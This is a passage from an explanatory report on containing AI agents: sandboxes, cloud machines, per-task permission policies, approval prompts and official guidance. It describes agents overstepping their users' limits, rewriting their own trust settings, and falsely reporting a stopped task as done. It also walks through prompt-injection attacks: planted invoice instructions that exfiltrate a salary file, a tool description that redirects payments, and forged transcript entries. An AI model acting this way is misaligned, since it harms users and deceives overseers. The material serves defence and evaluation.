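
Running under one account causes another leak. Programs often keep access keys in environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. Under all three agents, one process could read the variables of the same user's other processes. When Li and colleagues asked the model to read such a secret, it printed the secret in all five runs with Codex and in four of five with Claude Code. With Gemini, the model masked the secret every time, but no software required it to.

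All of these tests ran in containers, so they don't show how well Seatbelt contains an agent on a Mac. They also apply to particular versions from autumn 2026, and the companies change these products every few weeks.

### A virtual machine with a way into the browser

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, shows that an agent can be strongly contained and still hold much of its user's authority. When Anthropic launched it in January 2026, Cowork ran its commands in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. The user chose which folders to share with Cowork and could also connect it to Claude in Chrome.

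Suppose Maria shares one folder of invoices with the virtual machine. A command running there can't open her SSH keys, her browser's cookie files or the salary file, because none of them exists there. If an invoice leads the agent to run a harmful program, that program is also confined to the virtual machine.

Now Maria connects Cowork to her everyday browser so that it can download invoices from a supplier's website. The agent still can't read her cookie files, but it can have the browser open her webmail, and the browser attaches the cookies itself. If the salary file is also in the company's online storage, the agent may be able to open it there and share it with a stranger. None of this requires a flaw in the hypervisor, because the requests leave the virtual machine through a connection that Maria set up on purpose.

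The browser connection therefore needs its own limits. A separate browser profile, logged in only to the supplier's site, would preserve most of the benefit of the virtual machine. Other connectors need limits too. If Maria gives an agent a token that lets it read and send all her email, running the agent in a virtual machine won't prevent it from doing so.

The virtual machine still protects the local files she didn't share and limits the damage from malicious code. But someone judging the risk of such an agent also has to consider everything its connectors can reach, which may be much more than the shared folders.

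### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested how well protections from operating systems work in agents like OpenClaw. They sorted such agents into four kinds and took the most popular of each:

- OpenClaw itself, which aims for as many features as possible.
- IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite that runs many of its tools in sandboxes.
- Nanobot, whose core is under 6,000 lines of code.
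- NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs an ordinary OpenClaw inside a container with filtered network access and hidden credentials.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a clean copy before every attack. Small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel recorded which files the agent touched and which connections it made, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done.

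The attackers were people who were allowed to message the agent or had written a skill that it installed. They knew its source code and default settings but had no direct access to the computer. Each attack got up to three trials and counted as a success if any trial succeeded. The table shows how many attacks of each type succeeded.

| Attacks on | Number | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
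|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and downloaded programs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The sandbox around files, settings and secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Every attack on OpenClaw succeeded. By default it doesn't use a sandbox, so anyone who could message it could get it to change its own code or fetch a secret from its owner's home folder. Pirch and colleagues also blame an immature codebase that falls short of the project's documented security plans. For example, OpenClaw's security audit was meant to detect a risky programming command but missed it when the code was laid out differently.

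Other evidence also suggests that OpenClaw is immature. Between its release in November 2025 and late April 2026, it accumulated more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. The hundreds of malicious skills that VirusTotal documented in February are additional, since a harmful skill doesn't need a flaw in OpenClaw itself. These counts are now more than seven months old.

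The sandboxes in the other three agents stopped 13 of the 15 attacks aimed at them. The two that got through exploited small mistakes. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's standing instructions.

Separation inside the agents was much worse. The researchers could try 13 attacks of this type on those three agents, and 11 succeeded. In one attack, a user asked for a secret that another user had told the agent, and all four agents revealed it. None of the four blocked unauthorised messages either, so an attacker could make the agent write to someone who had never contacted it.

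NemoClaw's container kept the OpenClaw agent inside it away from the host's files and blocked connections to unapproved addresses. But OpenClaw still served every user with the same files and memory, and the container could not distinguish one user's text from another's, so all five attacks on the separation between users worked.

The totals make some of the comparisons look fairer than they are. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which works only on Linux and is off by default, because the project recommends it, but they left OpenClaw on its default settings. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, usually because the agent lacked the feature under attack. IronClaw was built for security and Nanobot to be small, but IronClaw did slightly worse on the attacks that applied, with 7 of 12 succeeding against it and 7 of 15 against Nanobot.

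The model also mattered more than the main table shows. All 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked when the researchers ran it with Qwen3.5-122b, an open model that followed instructions readily. When they repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, only 5 worked. They didn't rewrite the attacks for GPT-5.5 because of the cost, so a determined attacker could probably get more than 5 to work.

IronClaw gained less from the change. With GPT-5.5, six of the seven attacks that had succeeded before still worked. In the seventh, a request for another user's secret, the model fetched the secret but showed only a redacted version. When an agent retrieves private data before deciding whether to hide it, protection depends on the model's judgement.

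The study doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Some of the sixteen are less alarming than others, since many people want an agent that can open any web address. If only Maria can message her agent, the attacks between users don't affect her unless someone gets into her chat account. The researchers left out coding agents and tested a version of OpenClaw from April, well before version 2.0.

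### Containing the tools

Another approach is to put each tool in its own container. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs called tool servers offer tools through this protocol, for instance to read files or look up a map. These servers often run on the user's computer with all the user's access, and whoever wrote the server decides what it does.

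*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a permission system for these servers, modelled on Android's. The developer ships each server with a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific resources, such as one folder or one web address. A container then blocks the server from reaching anything else.

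If a map server secretly tries to send its requests to an attacker's address, AgentBound's container blocks the connection because the user has approved only the map company's address. This protection requires no changes to the server's code and doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

Most existing servers have no manifest, so the researchers had language models write manifests for 296 of the most popular ones from their source code. For each server, one model drafted five versions and another merged them. About 83 percent of the servers needed the network and 74 percent needed to read files, while few needed anything like a camera or a microphone. Most could therefore run with a short list of permissions.

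Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9 percent of the generated manifests were correct, but this figure is based on only about 21 developers who either accepted or rejected them. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74 percent never replied. About 17 developers accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, and a few were still discussing it. Developers who reply may also not be typical.

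The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two matched on 787 of 816 permissions, or about 96 percent, but many of those matches were easy because most servers plainly don't need most permissions. The generated manifest matched the handwritten one on every permission for 28 of the 48 servers.

Most of the errors were permissions missing from the generated manifest. These are safer errors, since a missing permission breaks a feature instead of exposing a file. They also cast doubt on Bühler and colleagues' finding that the manifests missed nothing. They base that finding on the absence of developer complaints about missing permissions, but their own comparison found 23 missing from half as many servers.

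The system adds very little delay. Containers added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup time, depending on the server and the computer. After that, reading a file or fetching a page took less than one millisecond longer on average. People who wait several seconds for a model's answer would not notice either delay.

In the security tests, AgentBound stopped attacks that tried to read forbidden files or contact unapproved addresses, including one by a server built to steal SSH keys. It couldn't stop attacks that used only permitted access. For example, one malicious server only told the time, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments that the agent made through a different tool. The attack worked because the server needed no forbidden access and the payment tool was allowed to make payments.

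AgentBound also doesn't cover what an agent does without a tool server. Pirch and colleagues note that agents increasingly use tools such as the shell directly rather than through the protocol. For those agents, AgentBound would need a second container around the agent itself. AgentBound is probably most useful for people who install many tools from strangers, because it can stop a malicious map server, for example, from reading their keys.

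### A process to confine, or an operating system?

Agents now manage files, start programs, run sub-agents, load extensions and save their state between sessions. These are an operating system's jobs, and Li and colleagues argue that any program doing them needs an operating system's protections inside it, as well as isolation from the rest of the computer. Most work on containing agents treats an agent as one more program and provides only the isolation.

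One study looked for agent equivalents of 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks. Only 11 had an equivalent that worked in essentially the same way. For 26, the function existed, but its protection depended on the model or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. The study found no equivalent for 65, most of which were protections.

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini all save a transcript of each session and load it when the user resumes the session. When the researchers added a false entry in the right format, each agent loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs. An attacker who could edit that file wouldn't need prompt injection. In bypass mode, two of the agents could also rewrite their own transcripts, so a transcript is poor evidence of what an agent did.

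Sub-agents had the same problem with permissions. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, even though sub-agents usually have much smaller jobs. When the researchers told Claude Code to stop a background task, it reported success, but the process kept running.

A sandbox around the whole agent would keep it away from Maria's SSH keys, but a false entry could still direct the agent to use anything the sandbox allows.

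People who favour confinement can reasonably reply that it demonstrably works, and Li and colleagues agree. They judged several defences by criteria from 1972, which require a protection to be impossible to avoid, safe from tampering, and simple enough to verify. A sandbox run by the host computer met all three criteria, while rules in the agent's instructions met none.

The count of 65 missing mechanisms also makes agents sound worse than they are. It gives a missing debugging tool the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the assessment is based on documentation and reasoning about the design, without an experiment. A real operating system also still runs underneath the agent, so if an agent has no memory limit for its tasks, the operating system can at least limit the memory of the whole agent.

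Even so, the main argument holds up, and NemoClaw is the best evidence for it. Its container was good, but the agent inside had no internal separation, so one user's secrets were accessible to another.

How much this matters depends on how many different things one agent handles. A sandbox may be enough for an agent that works for one person on one project and then shuts down, because there is little inside it to separate. There is much more to separate inside an assistant that serves a family for months, remembers everything and installs new skills.

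A practical compromise is to run several small agents instead of one large one. Each person or project gets an agent in its own container, with its own files and memory, so the operating system can enforce the separation that the agent itself lacks. This would have stopped the attack in which one user asked for another's secret. But the agents can't learn from each other's work, and somebody has to decide what to pass between them.

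Splitting doesn't help when a single task needs both private data and a stranger's text, such as checking a supplier's invoice against Maria's payment records. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs and labelling every piece of text with its source, so that software outside the model can apply rules to it. They found no deliberate policy of this kind in any of the four agents.

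Li and colleagues prioritize two other repairs. The first is a log that the agent can't alter. It would record every tool call and link each action to the text that caused it, though that link may be hard to establish. The second is a way to undo a task that goes wrong partway through. Existing systems can restore the files in a sandbox to an earlier state, so Maria could recover a spreadsheet that her agent had damaged. A sandbox can't take back a sent email, so an action like that needs a check before it happens.

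## Can access be limited task by task, and can people approve it?

Software can limit an agent's access task by task, as long as the agent works through tools with clear names and inputs. In recent tests, these limits stopped most attacks, though agents completed slightly fewer tasks. Approval prompts are much less effective because people approve nearly all of them, including those for dangerous actions.

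### Excess access

The access an agent needs depends on the request, so the limits have to come from the request too. But the person making the request may know nothing about security. Maria can say what she wants done with an invoice, but she can't be expected to know which folders, accounts and web addresses the job involves.

Follow-up requests make it harder to limit access task by task. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that by the time a user adds a second request, the agent's message list may already contain a stranger's text. Clearing the list and working out new permissions from scratch is secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. How to change the permissions safely without clearing the list is an open problem.

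The easy way out is to grant everything at once. The cost is excess access, which is what the agent has been granted minus what its current task needs. Suppose Maria uses an agent for four jobs:

| Task | Permissions it needs |
|---|---|
| Check an invoice | Read downloads, read payment records, write notes |
| Arrange a meeting | Read the calendar, change the calendar, send email |
| Compare printer prices | Open public web pages, read the budget, write notes |
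| Send the monthly pay summary | Read the salary file, read the staff list, send email |

Each of the four tasks needs three permissions. Two permissions are each needed by two tasks, so there are ten in all. If Maria grants all ten permanently, every task runs with seven permissions it doesn't need. For the invoice check, those seven include reading the salary file and sending email, the two permissions the invoice attack used.

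Counting permissions treats them all as equally dangerous, which they aren't. An agent with no excess access can also still be unsafe. The pay summary task requires both the salary file and email, so an instruction planted in the staff list could still make the agent send the summary to a stranger.

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a job in a simulated world, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. *ToolFence* (2026) sorted these attacks into 524 that require a tool the user's task doesn't and 85 that misuse a tool the task does require, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. Taking away every unneeded tool would therefore stop about 86 percent of the benchmark's attacks.

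An operating system can enforce such a limit. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran AgentDojo's agent on seL4, a small kernel built around capabilities, the kind of permission that Hardy preferred. The agent held capabilities only for the functions each task needed. When planted text fooled the model, it tried 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel blocked them all. But the researchers took each task's permitted functions from the benchmark's reference solutions, which don't exist for everyday requests like Maria's.

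### Rules that an administrator writes once

The folder limits in Microsoft's containers and the permission lists in AgentBound are fixed policies. *NOMOS* (2026) applies the same idea to individual tool calls by turning a company's written policy into automatic checks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, these checks reduced the attack success rate from about 45 percent to zero with both models tested.

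But the benchmark's score didn't include some of the damage. Planted instructions still redirected payments to payees the policy already accepted, and in nine test cases with one model, the agent carried out deletions the attacker had ordered. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the policy didn't forbid sending them.

A fixed policy suits an agent with one job, because people can work out and test the rules beforehand. It suits a general assistant much less well. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money, which an agent needs to refund somebody but not to summarise an inbox. A fixed policy must either allow the tool, which risks theft when the agent summarises an inbox, or forbid it, which makes refunds impossible.

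### A policy made from the request

Sapien, a system from Google researchers, writes a new policy for every task:

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, and writes the policy. It doesn't read any emails, files or web pages at this stage, so a stranger's text can't influence it.
2. The policy sets out which tool calls the agent may make, in what order and with what inputs. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears on the list.
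3. Ordinary software checks each call against the policy. If it refuses a call, it tells the agent why, and the agent can try something else.

Some jobs can't be planned this way. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy only lets the agent open the list. The policy model then writes the rest of the policy from what the list contains, so anyone who can edit the list can choose the agent's tasks.

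If Maria asked for a summary of an invoice, the policy would presumably let the agent read that file and little else. The software would block the agent from opening the salary file or sending an email, even if the invoice had tricked the agent into trying.

For the security test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. They counted an attack as blocked only if the policy allowed no sequence of calls that could carry it out. They compared Sapien with a simpler policy, also made from the request, which lists the permitted tools but doesn't restrict their inputs. The second benchmark, Toolathlon, has longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

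| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32% | 65% |

The Toolathlon results are lower because the researchers wrote attacks that use the task's own tools and data. In one attack, an agent compiling interview feedback changes a candidate's rejection to "strong hire". A list of allowed tools can't prevent that, and even Sapien's more detailed policies allowed about a third of these attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found the same weakness in a different system, where 14 of the 18 remaining failures involved the same type of action as the user's task.

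Agents complete only slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. On a sample of the longer tasks, four models together completed 43 of 80 runs, against 45 without Sapien. The failures often happened because the policy model had to predict what the data would look like. One policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had given, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

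The policy can be only as precise as the request. If Maria tells the agent to "send the supplier whatever they need", the policy can't restrict much. Sapien also assumes that the request really came from the user, so if a browser extension forged it, the policy would allow the actions needed to carry out the forged request.

### Rules about where data came from

A third kind of rule, called information-flow control, labels data with its source and restricts what an agent may do with it. SOPGuard did this for browser agents. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that much of the information needed for the labels already exists, such as an email's sender or the list of people who may open a document.

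Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine these labels with limits from the user's request. Just before a tool call takes effect, PACE freezes its inputs and looks for them in a record of the values the agent has handled. If an input matches a figure from a protected file, PACE links the call to that file. It then makes two checks:

- Path: could protected data, or text from an untrusted source, reach a harmful action through this call?
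- Authority: did the user's request authorise the call's effects, including the resource, the inputs and the amount spent?

On eight benchmarks with three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. It lowered the task completion rate by at most three percentage points. Attackers who adapted to it failed on all 30 targets, though with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 10 percent.

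These results are good, but they are weaker evidence for tracking data than they first appear. The researchers switched off parts of PACE on 1,167 pairs of cases and found that most of the security gain came from the authority check. The version they tested can restore a call that the path check had blocked, so their mathematical guarantee about data paths doesn't fully apply to it.

Tracking is also difficult because a model rewrites what it reads. PACE recognises exact copies and some standard encodings, but it can miss data that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. A stricter system could give everything the model writes the labels of everything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that this leads to "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. Strict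 rules can also stop an agent from following outside documentation that it needs.

Data-origin labels seem most useful when a request leaves out a detail. If Maria asks the agent to send the pay summary to "the accountant", a policy based only on her words can't specify an email address. A rule based on the labels could require the address to come from her contacts and reject one from an invoice.

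### Clicks are harder to check than tool calls

When an agent sends an email through a tool call, software can check the recipient, text and attachment against a policy. A click contains only two coordinates, and Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that rules written in terms of clicks and keystrokes are brittle.

For browser agents, a system called ceLLMate checks the requests the browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks to make a payment, the browser has to send a request for that payment. But ceLLMate needs website developers to explain what their requests mean, and turning a user's sentence into rules about those requests is still a research problem. Nor does ceLLMate cover ordinary desktop programs.

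Very general tools are nearly as hard to check as clicks. In the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool that could run any Python program, because it would have given the agent almost unlimited power. They kept the command line but required each policy to state which commands the agent could use. Desktop agents and unrestricted command-line agents are therefore the hardest to limit by task, and they hold some of the broadest access on a laptop.

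### How often people approve

If software can't determine whether an action is allowed, it can ask the user. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

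An automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Too many prompts can therefore lead people to grant the excess access the prompts were meant to prevent.

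### Fewer prompts

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts because the agent doesn't need permission for actions that can't affect anything outside the sandbox. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported 84 percent fewer prompts in internal use. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an agent, found that sandboxed agents stopped 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things, so these figures don't show whose sandbox is better. Cursor's remaining prompts are mostly about internet access, which is worth a person's attention.

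Automatic review replaces most of the other prompts with checks by a second model. Like Chrome's critic, Claude Code's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so neither a stranger's text nor the agent's explanations can easily influence it. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans in August 2026.

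In the March tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

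Automatic review also helps against planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with 72 attack scenarios, ten times each. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0 percent of attempts with full access and 5.8 percent with Codex's automatic review. Against Claude models, only 0.09 percent succeeded without automatic review and none succeeded with it.

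A planner can avoid some approval prompts by taking the rules into account from the start. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a planner that works with rules based on where data came from. It completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same rules without showing them to the planner.

### One approval, another action

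Even a careful user can't refuse an action that the software never asks about. Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, had this flaw. When a programmer first opens a project, Kiro asks whether to trust the folder. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, found that after this one approval, the agent could change any file in the project without asking again.

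Some of those files list commands that the editor runs when the project opens. An attacker could plant an instruction in documentation or on a web page that leads the agent to add a command to one of them. The next time the programmer opened the project, the editor would run the attacker's command with all of the programmer's access.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-10591, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. According to *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, version 0.11 fixed it. Kiro now requires explicit approval before the agent changes such a file. CISA listed no known exploitation when the public record appeared in June.

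*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a related flaw in Kiro. The user approved a request to fetch a web page, and hidden text on the page then led the agent to rewrite the list of tool servers that Kiro starts. Kiro started the attacker's server without waiting for approval. A pop-up about the new settings sometimes appeared, but Kiro loaded them whatever the user answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts, and AWS has since fixed this flaw too. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* had described similar attacks on Kiro's first release in 2025, so Amazon already had a warning about settings that the agent could rewrite.

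Trusting a folder and fetching a page were both reasonable to approve. The software was at fault for letting the agent turn a small permission into a much larger one. An agent shouldn't be able to change the files that set its own limits, and the operating system can enforce that more reliably than a prompt can.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

Approval prompts make the most sense for rare actions that nobody can undo, such as sending private data outside the company, paying money, or deleting something without a backup. For reversible actions, keeping a copy that the user can restore is usually better than prompting.

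Confirmation prompts are still needed when the policy is made from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to delete a folder, the policy allows the deletion even if the user named the wrong folder. Tiffany and colleagues leave this to a separate confirmation step, because the system can't tell from the request how much risk the user will accept. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

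Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to meaningful questions. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of individual permission requests but reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents. This shows that they don't approve everything by reflex, but not that they would notice an attack, since they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

Making prompts rare won't be enough, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt also has to name the file and the recipient. The forged approvals showed that it must appear where a browser extension can't alter it, too. With data-origin labels, the prompt could also show that the recipient's address came from an invoice, which should make Maria more likely to stop.

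Maria can judge whether a supplier should receive the salary file, but she probably can't judge whether to allow a shell command or a change to a settings file. If an agent on her laptop requests either, it would be safer for the company to refuse by default or refer the request to an administrator.

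## When should an agent run on a separate machine?

An always-on agent that runs commands or installs skills written by other people should have its own machine, because it can't leak or damage files that aren't there. For an agent that only works in the browser, a separate browser profile is usually enough. In both cases, the accounts the agent can use matter as much as the machine. If Maria logs the agent in to her usual mailbox, a planted instruction can direct it to her mail whichever computer it runs on.

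### Four places to run an agent

| Where it runs | Files in reach | Logins in reach | Networks in reach | Cost | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday computer | Everything the owner can open | All of them | The home or office network | None | None |
| Separate browser profile | Few, if the agent works only in the browser | Those made in that profile | Same as the everyday computer | None | Tabs and logins in the usual profile |
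| Spare computer | Those copied or synchronised to it | Those made on it | The home network, unless the owner prevents it | A computer and its upkeep | The everyday computer's files and screen |
| Company cloud computer | Those the company shares with the agent | Those the company assigns | Those the company connects | An hourly fee and licences | Local files and devices |

A separate browser profile is the best value for a browser agent, since it is free and keeps the agent away from Maria's bank and payroll logins. But it separates only browser data. An agent that can run commands does so under her operating-system account, so it can open the files of both profiles.

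A spare computer separates the agent from much more, as long as it doesn't hold the same data. If Maria signs in to it with her usual Apple or Microsoft account, it may download her documents and saved passwords. *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked*, by the security company DefectDojo, recommends a virtual machine or a separate computer such as a Mac Mini on a guest network, with "burner" accounts created for the agent. Without the guest network, the agent could still connect to the router and the family's other computers. An old laptop is enough if it still gets security updates.

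Someone without a spare computer can rent a virtual server. The server has no route to the home network, but a careless owner can easily leave it open to the internet, and many OpenClaw users have done so.

For coding, McKerchar recommends cloud services such as the web version of Codex over a sandbox on the developer's computer, because they separate files and programs better and need less configuration. But a company usually can't install its own security software on a machine it doesn't control.

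### Windows 365 for Agents

Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft announced as generally available in June 2026, gives companies Windows computers in the cloud for agents to use. Each company sets up a pool of them and decides which agents may use it. When an agent has a task, it takes a computer from the pool and signs in with its own company account. Microsoft says that agents never reuse or impersonate a person's credentials, and that people don't use these machines for their own work.

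Conditional Access checks the agent's identity and the state of the cloud computer before letting the agent connect. Microsoft's *Security overview* says that when the session ends, the service destroys all credentials and tokens on the machine and resets it to its original state. The reset would also remove a harmful program that an invoice had led the agent to install.

The reset also erases any notes and unfinished work the agent will need later, so the company has to store them elsewhere. Somebody also has to give the agent access to each folder and mailbox it needs. That takes time, but it makes the company decide what the agent may access.

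Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* lists a price of $0.40 per hour in the United States and $0.52 in the UK and most of Europe. A computer that is always available costs an extra $5 a month in the US. At US prices, an agent working eight hours a day for 22 days would cost about $70 on demand, while one running continuously for a 30-day month would cost about $293, including the extra fee. For the preview, Microsoft also required an Agent 365 licence, an Intune licence and an Azure subscription, so this option suits companies more than families.

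### The same mailbox on another machine

Suppose Maria's company moves her agent to one of these cloud computers and gives it access to her mailbox and the salary folder so it can continue its work. When the supplier's invoice arrives by email, the agent follows the planted instruction, opens the salary file in the company's online storage and emails it to the attacker. Moving the agent off her laptop doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack doesn't involve the laptop.

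Resetting the cloud computer doesn't recall the email and may not remove the attacker's access. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) explains that attackers often keep control by changing settings, for example by adding a scheduled task or getting consent for a new app. The reset would delete a task scheduled on the cloud computer, but the app's consent would remain in effect on the online service until somebody revoked it. An attacker with access to the mailbox can also get into other accounts, because many websites send password-reset links by email.

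The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives a similar example. A company lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent relies on, and can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's access. Running the agent on a well-isolated computer would not prevent those payments, because the company had authorised the agent to approve payments.

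The move would still protect the SSH keys and private documents on Maria's laptop. With its own identity, the agent would also appear separately in the company's logs. But some agents run in the cloud without a separate identity. According to Microsoft's product blog, Microsoft Mechanics, Microsoft Scout, which uses the OpenClaw software, runs on a person's own cloud computer "using your identity, your files, and your apps". Running Scout in the cloud protects files that exist only on the laptop, but a planted instruction could still cause it to misuse the person's online accounts.

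Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning what a failure could damage. If an agent has the same keys, grants and sessions after moving to a separate machine, the move has protected mainly local files and programs.

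### Official and industry advice

Microsoft's February guidance on OpenClaw is the most specific about where to run an agent. Microsoft says OpenClaw is not suitable for an ordinary personal or work computer. It advises anyone evaluating OpenClaw to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data, and to expect to rebuild the machine regularly. Microsoft adds that for most organisations the right decision may be not to run OpenClaw at all.

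Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also advises against installing OpenClaw on a main computer that holds sensitive data. Its *Case Study* (2026) recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, and several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. It warns that a container or virtual machine may not isolate the agent well enough by itself, but the reason it gives, that containers share the main system's kernel, doesn't apply to virtual machines. IMDA's better advice is to test the limits by asking the agent to do something forbidden, such as opening a file it shouldn't be able to read.

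Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published the Australian guidance with the procurement example. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to give agents little access at first, add more gradually, and keep high-risk agents in separate parts of their systems.

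In August, the NCSC recommended running higher-risk agents in a robust sandbox, with network access off by default and short-lived credentials. The advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it.

These organisations broadly agree, but their advice is based on expert judgement and known flaws, not on measurements of how much a separate machine reduces the number of successful attacks. The rule about low-risk tasks also rules out two of the four jobs Maria gives her agent, checking invoices and sending the pay summary, which are probably the ones she most wants help with. Comparing printer prices clearly qualifies, and arranging a meeting might.

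Microsoft's position has become less clear. In June, the company announced that OpenClaw could run on Windows inside Microsoft's execution containers, which have since reached general release. Microsoft's February advice may therefore now be too strict for some uses, but it still seems right for anyone who would otherwise run OpenClaw with its default settings.

### Who is responsible for what

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published in June, divides responsibility for an agent's security among five groups:

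- Developers of the models should anticipate how people will use them and defend them against prompt injection and corrupted memory.
- Deployers, who offer an agent to users, should provide sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs.
- Tool and harness providers supply the tools and the software around the model.
- Third parties, such as shops whose websites agents visit, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
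- Users decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant or revoke.

The Forum lists specific controls for deployers but only describes what tool providers supply, without assigning them any duty. This is a serious gap because a malicious skill or a carelessly run tool server can undo everyone else's security work.

The Forum also points out that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants. But users can only choose sensibly if the product lets them, and Windows' single setting for six folders doesn't. The Forum's members make many of these products, so they have an interest in how much responsibility falls on users.

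If Maria installs OpenClaw herself, no company acts as the deployer, so she would have to set up the sandbox, monitoring and logs and choose the permissions. Microsoft makes the same point about organisations that run such agents themselves. This is a strong reason for most households to avoid self-hosted agents or give them very little access.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that strict limits make agents less useful. Granting a permission for one task and then removing it works badly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. An agent doing that job needs continuing access to the inbox, wherever it runs.

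### Bans and what they miss

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen credentials and mistaken purchases. The firm also worried that employees would use the browser to complete their security training.

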